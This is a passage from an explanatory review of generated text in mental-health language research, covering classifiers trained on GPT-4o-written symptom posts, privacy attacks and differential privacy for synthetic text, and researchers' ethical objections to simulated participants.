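However, a language model wrote all the posts about the topics, while people wrote the unrelated ones. Because the mixture contained generated text, that version of ALBERT may partly have learned to tell generated writing from human writing. Style alone should raise the distance for every topic, but the distance fell for two topics, so style probably isn't the whole explanation.

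A distinct representation also doesn't prove that the classifier uses the topic to make decisions. Ghanadian and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest strengthening or suppressing individual features to see whether the predictions change.

### Symptoms written by GPT-4o

*SynSym*, published in March 2026, is a stronger test. Its classifier has to identify which depressive symptoms a post expresses, and its test posts come from three separate datasets. GPT-4o wrote the training text in stages:

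1. It broke each of 14 symptoms into narrower ideas, about 18 per symptom, which the researchers then edited.
2. It wrote 50 first-person statements for each idea, half in clinical language and half in the everyday language of social media.
3. It wrote posts combining two to five symptoms, guided by clinical research on which symptoms occur together.
4. It rated how well each text matched its intended symptoms, and the researchers removed texts that scored 1 or 2 out of 5.

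The researchers asked for clinical language because models tend to replace direct mentions of subjects such as self-harm and loss of libido with something vaguer. The same tendency may explain why suicide is missing from HeadRoom.

The process left 18,254 texts, of which 12,621 express a single symptom. The 253 narrower ideas should have produced 12,650 such texts, so the final check apparently rejected almost none of them. Two psychiatrists rated how accurately 300 of the texts conveyed the intended symptoms, and their average ratings were 4.99 and 5.00 out of 5.

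Ratings so close to the maximum suggest that the generated texts are unusually explicit, because real posts are much harder to label. When a mental health professional relabelled part of PRIMATE, one of the three real datasets, the new labels hardly agreed with the original ones (kappa 0.09).

PRIMATE consists of long Reddit posts. PsySym, also from Reddit, has short, direct descriptions of symptoms, while D2S has tweets that are often figurative or sarcastic. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all symptoms so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The classifier is MentalBERT, a small language model adapted to mental-health text, in every row except the last.

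| Training data | PsySym | PRIMATE | D2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.811 | 0.643 | 0.603 |
| Generated texts | 0.778 | 0.557 | 0.518 |
| Generated texts, then real posts | 0.830 | 0.650 | 0.614 |
| Real posts plus paraphrases made by machine translation | 0.817 | 0.641 | 0.600 |
| None (GPT-4o labels the posts itself) | 0.808 | 0.567 | 0.588 |

Detectors trained only on generated text reached 96% of the real-data score on PsySym and about 86% on the other two datasets. The researchers call these results comparable, which is fair for PsySym. But PsySym was also the easiest dataset for generated text to match, because its posts are the most direct and the 14 symptom categories came from it.

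The D2S result needs a larger qualification because the two classifiers were tested on different versions of the tweets. *SynSym*'s texts deliberately leave out figurative language, such as comparing one's thoughts to a sinking ship. So before testing the classifier trained only on generated text, the researchers had a language model rewrite the tweets in clearer, more clinical wording. The classifier trained on real tweets was tested on the originals. Working out what a figurative tweet means is a large part of the task, and the language model had already done much of that for the first classifier. That classifier's score on the original tweets is unknown but probably lower than 0.518.

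Unreliable labels may partly explain the low score on PRIMATE. The classifier trained on generated text found more of the labelled symptoms than the one trained on real posts (a recall of 0.71 against 0.63), but it also reported many symptoms that the labels didn't include. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct. The researchers also ran this classifier on each long post sentence by sentence and pooled the symptoms it found, which would tend to increase the number of both labelled and unlabelled symptoms it reported.

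### When adding generated text helps

Training detectors first on generated texts and then on real posts gave the best macro-F1 score on all three datasets. The improvement over training on real posts alone was clear on PsySym. On the other two datasets, it was 0.007 and 0.011, less than the scores varied between repeated runs.

Careful generation mattered more than having extra posts. The researchers repeated the experiment with cruder text, generated without the narrower ideas, the two styles, the clinical research or the final check. After training on this text and then on real posts, the classifier scored 0.812 on PsySym, 0.625 on PRIMATE and 0.585 on D2S. Compared with training on real posts alone, this was practically the same on PsySym and slightly worse on the other two. A researcher who simply asks a model to write a few thousand posts as a person with depression may therefore gain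 nothing.

*SynSym* also did well on symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, eating disorders and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. PsySym has few examples of these symptoms, and classifiers trained only on real posts detected them poorly. Generated text is most attractive in such cases, where the alternative is a few dozen real examples.

### Moving to a new platform

The best argument for *SynSym* comes from a test of how well training carries over to other datasets. A charity looking for people in distress on a new forum rarely has labelled posts from that forum, so it has to use a classifier trained on other data. The researchers trained MentalBERT on each dataset and tested it on all three.

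| Training data | Tested on PsySym | Tested on PRIMATE | Tested on D2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsySym | 0.811 | 0.510 | 0.380 |
| PRIMATE | 0.440 | 0.643 | 0.340 |
| D2S | 0.412 | 0.425 | 0.603 |
| The two other real datasets together | 0.476 | 0.257 | 0.434 |
| *SynSym* | 0.778 | 0.557 | 0.518 |

On PsySym, the classifier trained on generated text scored 0.778, while the best classifier trained on real data from elsewhere scored 0.476. The lead was smaller on PRIMATE, where the scores were 0.557 and 0.510. The lead on D2S is uncertain because the generated-text classifier's training data again included the rewritten tweets.

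Classifiers trained on one real dataset often do poorly on another. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) tested four classifiers trained on real posts and measured their AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random post labelled with the condition above a random post labelled without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The classifiers scored only 0.60 to 0.63 for depression on Reddit and 0.52 to 0.54 for stress on Twitter. Some of the test labels only approximated the conditions, which may explain part of the failure.

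Different labelling rules probably also explain some of *SynSym*'s advantage. Training on PsySym and D2S together gave a lower score on PRIMATE than training on either one alone. This suggests that the datasets apply different standards for when a symptom is present, because more examples would normally raise the score. The generated texts follow one standard, and there are about ten times as many of them as posts in any of the real datasets.

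Anyone who can use GPT-4o to write training texts can also ask it to label the posts directly. It did so more accurately than the classifier trained on its texts, on all three datasets and without rewritten tweets. But a small classifier costs much less to run on millions of posts, and an organisation can run it on its own computers without sending posts to an outside company. A leading model of late 2026, which none of these studies tested, would probably write better training texts than GPT-4o, but it would probably label posts better as well.

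### Interviews reduced to summaries

In *Synthetic Data Generation with LLM for Improved Depression Prediction* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a detector trained only on generated text outperformed one trained on real data. The study used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews with 189 people who had also completed the PHQ-8. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, summarised each of the 103 training interviews and described the emotions in it. It then wrote three new versions of each summary, 309 in total, each with a different life story and a randomly chosen PHQ-8 score.

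Kang and colleagues trained the language model BERT to predict PHQ-8 scores and calculated its root mean square error, a measure of typical error, in points, that gives extra weight to large mistakes. The error was 5.59 with real interviews, 4.80 with generated summaries and 4.64 with both. They concluded that generated data could substitute for real data when access to the latter is limited.

But the transcripts of the real interviews were too long for BERT, so the study used Llama's summaries of them instead, in both training and testing. It therefore compares invented summaries with factual ones written by the same model, and can't show whether a model can imitate the way a person with depression talks.

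The generated set also had two advantages unrelated to the quality of its text. It was three times as large as the real set, and its scores were spread across the whole scale, whereas only 46 of the 189 real people scored 10 or more. Repeating the real summaries of severely depressed people during training might have achieved some of the same improvement, but Kang and colleagues didn't try this.

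The real-data baseline was also weak. An earlier system trained on the original transcripts had an error of 4.67, which was lower than the error with generated summaries alone and almost the same as the best result. The generated summaries made up for poor use of the real interviews, and each summary had to be generated from a real interview.

### Scores from generated test posts

Many studies never test on real text. In their survey, Apartsin and Aperstein present 13 of their own case studies, mostly based on student projects, in which models generate clinical messages and a classifier learns from them. The messages include reports from ambulance crews, questions from women recovering from caesarean sections, and accounts of distress from people with cancer. Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge that almost all of the case studies also test on generated text.

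In the caesarean study, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages, each with a severity set in advance. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to judge the severity of 750 messages, it was right 98% of the time. This shows that the model can recognise the severity its own messages were written to convey, but a frightened woman with a haemorrhage might describe it quite differently. Apartsin and Aperstein describe such a model as "measured against a world its own family generated".

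The clearest exception concerns questions about medicines. Two reviewers labelled 5,000 real questions from a forum, and GPT-4.1 wrote extra examples of the rare critical ones for training. Adding these examples raised GPT-4.1's macro-F1 on real questions from 0.78 to 0.85. The result supports adding generated questions to real ones, since real questions made up much of the training data.

Scores on generated posts can greatly overstate how well a model performs on real ones. For *Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors*, Lorge, Joyce and Kormilitzin (2024) collected Reddit posts by people aged 12 to 19, which psychiatrists labelled for trauma, symptoms and other details. GPT-4 named the specific problem correctly 48% of the time in the real posts and 72% of the time in posts it had written. Lorge and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater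 complexity of real posts, not to GPT-4 being better at analysing its own writing.

The generated posts also had a different mix of problems from the real ones. Emotional abuse was the most common trauma in the real posts, but GPT-4 wrote most often about school bullying and GPT-3.5 about sexual abuse. Eating disorders were the second most common condition in the generated posts and the eighth in the real ones. The generated sets had only 500 sentences each, so the exact ranks are uncertain. Several of the overrepresented problems were examples in the prompt, which may be why they appeared so often.

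In the suicide study, ALBERT trained on GPT-3.5's topic-based texts had an accuracy of 0.81 on generated test posts but 0.71 on real users' posts. The version trained on real users' posts scored 0.67 on the generated ones, so a researcher who tested only on generated posts would have chosen the wrong classifier.

### Why unrealistic text can still be useful

A training set doesn't have to be a faithful sample. Suppose half the posts in a training set come from depressed writers, but only a tenth of the writers on a real forum are depressed. The training set overstates how common depression is by a factor of five, but a researcher can correct for this with one division. Say the classifier gives a post an 80% chance of coming from a depressed writer, or odds of 4 to 1. Depressed writers were as common as others in training, but on the forum they are outnumbered 9 to 1, so the researcher divides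 the odds by 9 and gets 4 to 9, or a 31% chance.

The correction works because the classifier learned how depressed writers' posts differ from other people's, and that difference doesn't depend on how many posts each group has. For the same reason, it helps to include many examples of rare symptoms. The rarest symptom in *SynSym* has 1,186 texts, compared with 46 posts in D2S and 51 in PsySym.

Even text that nobody would post can help train a detector. *SynSym*'s clinical statements resemble a doctor's notes more than a Reddit post, but removing the two-style design lowered the score on PsySym from 0.817 to 0.809. The effect is small, but if realism were what made training text useful, one would expect the score to rise.

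A classifier can also work when the generated people in its training data are too much alike. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* based its generated interview sessions on personas adapted from TalkDep, the set that *The Average Patient* found varied too little, and fewer than 1% of the sessions failed human review. Too little variety would ruin an estimate of how symptoms differ between patients, but it may do little harm in training if real interviews supply the missing variety.

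Errors do more harm when they differ between the two classes. If a researcher adds generated posts only to the depressed class, the classifier can learn to treat a language model's stylistic habits as signs of depression. Münker and colleagues found that such habits persist even when each post is believable on its own. The recovery stories in the suicide study carry a similar risk because hope appears in only one class. Adjusting the odds can't correct a classifier that has learned the wrong difference between the classes.

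Generated text may also entirely omit what people with depression say about enjoyable, everyday things. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* splits the DAIC-WOZ interviews into passages of up to 50 words and gives each passage its speaker's scores. One passage with the highest rating for depression is about going out for Hawaiian food with the family and having fun together. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 for messages from somebody likely to be suffering from depression, a prompt unlikely to produce such a passage. A classifier trained on those messages may not recognise a depressed person who is talking about something pleasant.

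## Privacy, consent and lived experience

There is a serious ethical case for generated text, and a researcher might accept somewhat less accurate text if it protected the people being studied. A relative or colleague can recognize who wrote a post about depression even without a name. An invented post has no writer to identify, so researchers can publish it and send it to anyone who wants to check their work. They also don't have to ask somebody in distress to describe a bereavement or a suicide attempt to a stranger.

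This case is strongest when the text really is invented. But researchers often generate the more realistic text from real people's words or records, and then need to test how much it reveals about those people.

### Therapy dialogues made from questionnaires

Privacy law makes therapy transcripts very hard to share. *Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead used questionnaire results and background details from 2,090 anonymised people in two German cities, some with major depression and others in a comparison group. The terms of access forbade sending even this data to an outside company such as OpenAI.

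SQPsych, a system built by Vu and colleagues, turns each person's data into plain sentences and gives them to open models running on the researchers' own computers. One copy of a model plays the client and another plays a therapist who uses cognitive behavioural therapy, in a conversation of at least 15 turns. Seven models each produced 2,090 conversations. Vu and colleagues released the conversations, but access to the questionnaires remains restricted.

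The models received no patient's words, so they could not copy any. But the background details included age, education, employment, number of children and the age at which the depression began. If a dialogue repeats enough of these, a former colleague might recognise the client and learn how severe the depression was. Vu and colleagues state that SQPsych leaks no sensitive data, but their main tests assess the quality of the therapy rather than privacy. They also sent a sample of the dialogues to commercial models for scoring, which is safe only if that statement is true.

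The dialogues may reveal little about the people whose data they are based on, because the questionnaires may have had little effect on the simulated clients. Two psychotherapists scored samples generated with and without the questionnaires. Including the questionnaires raised the simulated therapist's score for six of the seven models, but barely changed the client's score for most models. The client criteria covered qualities such as brevity, hesitation and simple language, so they didn't measure whether a client resembled the real person. If little of that person comes through, the dialogues are safer to release but weaker evidence about depression.

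### What generated text can reveal

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a "common and dangerous misconception". The main reason is that a model can memorise details of particular training examples as well as general patterns, and those details can reappear in its output.

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes the main privacy attacks. In membership inference, an attacker who has a text tries to work out whether it was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and tries to fill in a missing detail. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover a whole record.

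If everyone in a training set has depression, proving that a text was in the set reveals the writer's diagnosis. This matters little for a post on r/depression, which already reveals as much, but more for a clinic's notes or the answers to a confidential survey. Membership inference, the attempt to determine whether a text was in a training set, is also a useful general test of privacy, because a system that resists it also resists the more damaging attacks (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, *The Canary's Echo*, 2025).

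The risk depends largely on how the researcher generates the text. A bare persona prompt, like those behind HeadRoom, uses no private dataset, so anything personal in the output could come only from the model's original training data. A rewrite starts from one person's post and keeps the events it describes. The brother of the woman in the earlier example, who can't sleep because he owes her money, would recognise her at once, even if the model changed every sentence and removed her name. The better a rewrite preserves what a researcher wants to study, the more it exposes her, and a dataset that pairs rewrites with the originals gives her no privacy because it includes her own post.

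The privacy risk of fine-tuning falls somewhere in between. The model learns from thousands of posts, and each post it generates may draw on many of them, so an attacker usually has less evidence about any one original post.

### Finding traces of real records

Meeus and colleagues showed that an attacker can find such traces even when they see only the generated text. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on film reviews or news articles, adding about 500 test passages to the training data and keeping another 500 out. The fine-tuned model then generated a new collection of texts. The attacker counted which words followed which in that collection and used the counts to calculate how probable each test passage was. They then did the same with collections from other models, half of which had the passage in their training data, and compared the results. A passage that was more probable than expected had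 probably been in the training data.

This attack reached an AUC of 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Searching for generated texts that resembled the passage worked less well, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.60. Most four-word sequences from the test passages never appeared in the generated text. A collection of generated texts can therefore reveal what was in the training data without containing a recognisable copy of it.

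Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, built a stronger attack by training a second language model on the generated text. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on emails from the company Enron, mixed with 3,000 invented test messages, and had it write 100,000 new emails. They trained the second model on these new emails, then gave it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a test message and asked for the next ten. The second model completed more of the test messages that had been in the original training data than similar messages that had not. Mitchell and colleagues also found that releasing only the generated text protects people much more than releasing the fine-tuned model.

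Both results probably overstate the danger to somebody who posts once, because Meeus and colleagues repeated each test passage at least 12 times in the training data, and Mitchell and colleagues repeated each message ten times in their main tests. But people with depression often write about the same problem in many posts.

### Differential privacy

The standard defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the output. Imagine running the whole process twice, once with a certain woman's post in the data and once without it. The process is differentially private if every possible result is almost as likely either way. Formally, for any set of results *S* and any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record,

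P(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(result from *D*′ is in *S*) + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and smaller values protect privacy more. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for failure. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the protection as reasonable when ε is below 10 and strong when it is below 1.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the woman's post was in the data, or odds of 1 to 9. If we ignore δ, seeing the generated text can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, this factor is about 2.7, which raises the chance to 23% at most. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the attacker could become almost certain. An ε of 10 therefore guarantees very little privacy, although real attackers usually learn far less than the limit allows.

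The strength of the protection also depends on what counts as one record. If each post is a record, a woman who mentions a custody hearing in 40 posts has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests, because the model can learn about the hearing from the other 39 even if one post is left out. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend treating everything a person wrote as one record where possible, although this is harder to do.

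To train a model this way, researchers usually limit how far each example can change it and add random noise to every change. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for real records that appear only once. Their dataset closest to depression posts, PsyTAR, holds 5,102 short social-media posts about drug side effects. They attacked the most unusual posts, using text generated by a small Llama model in three ways. The percentages below are the shares of training posts that the attacker identified while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the others.

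| How the generator used the private posts | AUC, no differential privacy | Identified | AUC, ε = 1 | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on them | 0.80 | 53% | 0.60 | 11% |
| Prompting, guided by statistics about them | 0.64 | 13% | 0.63 | 15% |
| Steering the model with a summary of them | 0.60 | 19% | 0.60 | 6% |

Fine-tuning without protection is clearly dangerous, and differential privacy removes most of that danger. The AUCs near 0.60 are harder to interpret because each comes from about 100 generated collections, roughly half of them with a target post in the training data, and Sun and colleagues reported the best of 32 scoring methods. By a rough calculation, the best of 32 methods that guessed at random would often reach 0.55 to 0.60, so luck could account for much of the apparent remaining leak. However, unusual posts stayed easier to detect than randomly chosen ones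 under the same procedure, which is harder to explain by luck.

### The cost in rare details

Differential privacy makes generated posts shorter and plainer. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) fine-tuned five models on Reddit posts from forums on depression, suicide and related subjects. Their main results cover three of the models. Without differential privacy, the generated posts averaged 144 to 153 tokens, close to the 142 of the originals. At ε = 1, the averages fell by 43% to 57%, to between 62 and 84 tokens. (The figure of "at least 77 %" in the abstract comes from treating a ratio of 1.77 as a 77% reduction.) The posts also became less grammatical and less varied in wording.

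Çano and Habernal didn't examine what the missing half would have contained, but rare details are the most likely to be lost. The generator in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) is designed to keep its output away from rare texts. In a set of Yelp reviews where 20% counted as rare, 77% to 86% of the originals had a close match in the generated text. In a collection where 90% counted as rare, only 3% or 4% did.

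This is a serious drawback in research on stressors. In the earlier example of 100 people naming their main stressor, 15 named something that nobody else did, and differential privacy is designed to hide contributions like theirs. A researcher therefore can't keep these people's stories and also have a strong guarantee that no trace of them remains.

### A privacy audit of psychiatric reports

Many researchers check privacy by measuring how similar generated text is to real text. Iglesias, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues did this in *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy* (April 2026) for reports on patients' mental state from a psychiatric emergency clinic in Madrid. For each of 94 diagnostic codes, they put ten real reports into a prompt and asked for ten new ones. They converted the reports into vectors and measured the distance from each generated report to the nearest real one. They counted any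 generated report closer than 0.05 as plagiarised.

| Model | Average distance to nearest real report | Plagiarised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.186 | 6% |
| OpenBioLLM | 0.203 | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.232 | 2.3% |

Iglesias and colleagues concluded that all three models preserved patients' privacy because the average distances were well above 0.05, but an average can hide individual copied reports. If a model copies one patient's report and invents nine others, the average may still be well above 0.05 even though that patient's report is exposed. OpenBioLLM had a larger average distance than DeepSeek-R1 but also more plagiarised reports. If it wrote 940 reports, ten for each code, about 94 of them failed the researchers' own test.

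The 10% could also overstate the problem. The real reports average only 48 characters, so two patients with the same diagnosis may have almost identical ones. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) likewise found that much of the text medical models repeat word for word appears in many patients' records, so it doesn't expose any one patient. Iglesias and colleagues could have checked how often one real report falls within 0.05 of another. If that also happens 10% of the time, the plagiarism figure is little evidence of copying.

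They reported no membership inference test, which would have been more informative. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, warn that similarity checks and averages can hide that a model has memorised individual patients. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) reports a better result and interprets it more cautiously. Only 13 of the 210,039 different ten-token sequences in its generated notes also occurred in the 63,142 real ones. It treats this as evidence against copying but not as a formal guarantee of privacy.

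### Interviewing a simulated participant

Perfect privacy would not remove the other ethical objections to generated text. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 qualitative researchers in the United States, 16 of them academics. The interviewees studied subjects such as gig work, accessibility and remote learning. Each brought a transcript of a real interview and spent 30 to 45 minutes trying to recreate it with GPT-4-turbo. They wrote a description of the participant, then asked the model questions from the original study.

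At first, many researchers were surprised by how closely the model's answers matched what their participants had told them. After several questions, they began to notice that things were missing, and some felt there was no tangible person behind the words. Real drivers told stories about a car breaking down on a Saturday evening, whereas the model tended to produce a tidy list of concerns. One researcher said it was like reading study notes for an interview.

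The researchers also couldn't tell whose view the model's answers expressed. In answers about software that manages workers, the model mixed an imaginary worker's complaints with benefits that managers believe in but workers often don't experience. When another researcher asked about "experiences" with an app instead of "concerns", the answers changed to match the wording.

The researcher's assumptions had more influence when a model played the participant than in a real interview. Whoever writes the participant's description decides in advance who that person is, and can rerun the prompt until the answer fits their expectations. Real participants also contradict researchers' assumptions. One researcher had assumed that drivers got little information from their apps, but some drivers replied that they had all they needed. The model rarely disagreed unless told to. It also held nothing back,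 whereas a real gig worker had declined to say more about a sensitive subject.

Several researchers feared that generated answers would erase the communities they studied, partly through stereotypes and partly because the answers were so polite and correct. Occupational therapists first told one researcher that they try not to separate people with dementia from other residents, but by the fourth day they admitted that they often have to. The researcher thought a model might give the first answer but would miss the contradiction. Others worried that simulation would make interviews look unnecessary and further damage trust among communities that researchers have exploited before.

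This study records what experienced interviewers noticed and is not a controlled comparison. The interviewers knew which answers came from the model, and most were sceptical before they started. None of the listed projects was about depression, and GPT-4-turbo is now several generations old. But many of the objections are based on specific differences from real transcripts, and some are consistent with the finding that simulated patients disclose too readily.

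### Piloting, training and sparing people distress

Most of the 19 thought generated answers could, at best, help test questions before a study when pilot participants are hard to find. Some also suggested using generated answers to train new interviewers. The 19 reached no consensus on either use.

Piloting a study's questions on a language model can catch some faults. If a question about sleep produces an answer about work, the wording may be unclear. But a pilot for a depression study also has to show whether a question upsets people or makes them stop talking, and a model's output is poor evidence of either. One researcher warned that generated answers could also steer a project towards subjects that real participants wouldn't have raised. A pilot with a model could therefore come before one with people but couldn't replace it.

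Language models have similar limits when used to train interviewers. A novice can practise follow-up questions on a model without risk to a patient, but gets little practice at managing emotions, including their own, which is a large part of interviewing. Novices may even learn bad habits, such as neglecting to build trust, because a model answers fully without it. This is a particular concern with depression, since simulated patients often recover within a few turns.

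Sparing people distress is a better reason to use generated text. The interviewees agreed that questions about painful experiences can retraumatise people, but they also described participants who were eager for somebody to hear their story. A researcher who uses a model instead takes away their choice to tell it. Kapania and colleagues point out that generated text can also cause distress, because researchers would need to ask members of a community whether it is accurate, and reading a false version of one's own experience can be upsetting.

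### What the original writers agreed to

Even a post invented by a language model depends on what people once wrote about their own depression. In 2024, Google and OpenAI signed contracts with Reddit for access to its posts, and people who wrote there for support may never have imagined that their words would help a model simulate a patient. Using differential privacy to hide their contribution doesn't mean they consented. Kapania and colleagues cite a study by Fiesler and Proferes in which many Twitter users said that researchers should not use their tweets without explicit consent.

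Collecting real Reddit posts without asking the people who wrote them raises much the same problem, so such a corpus is no better than HeadRoom in this respect. Studies like that of Rutter and colleagues are preferable to both here, because their participants chose to reveal their accounts.

People with depression may not share the views of Twitter users in general. Some might prefer simulation to having strangers read their posts, while others might find simulation insulting. None of the studies discussed here asked them. A useful survey would show them examples, such as a real post quoted in a paper, a rewritten version of it and a post generated by a model trained on the same forum, and ask which they would accept.

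### Objections that accuracy can't answer

Better models could resolve several of the interviewers' objections. They might generate more vivid stories and answers that disagree with a question, keep to one person's point of view, and reproduce more of the variety within a community. Researchers can test for each of these improvements by comparing generated answers with human interviews, and they can also test for privacy leaks.

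Other objections would remain even if generated posts matched those of people with depression on every measure. If a generated post described a nurse mocking a patient after a suicide attempt, a researcher could not report the incident as real, ask the patient what happened next or alert the hospital. There would also be no participant who could correct the researcher's reading of the post, refuse to answer questions or withdraw from the study. Kapania and colleagues invoke the principle "nothing about us without us", which asks researchers to involve the people they study in decisions about the research. Using a model to imitate patients' opinions of a study would not involve them in those decisions, even if the imitation were perfect.
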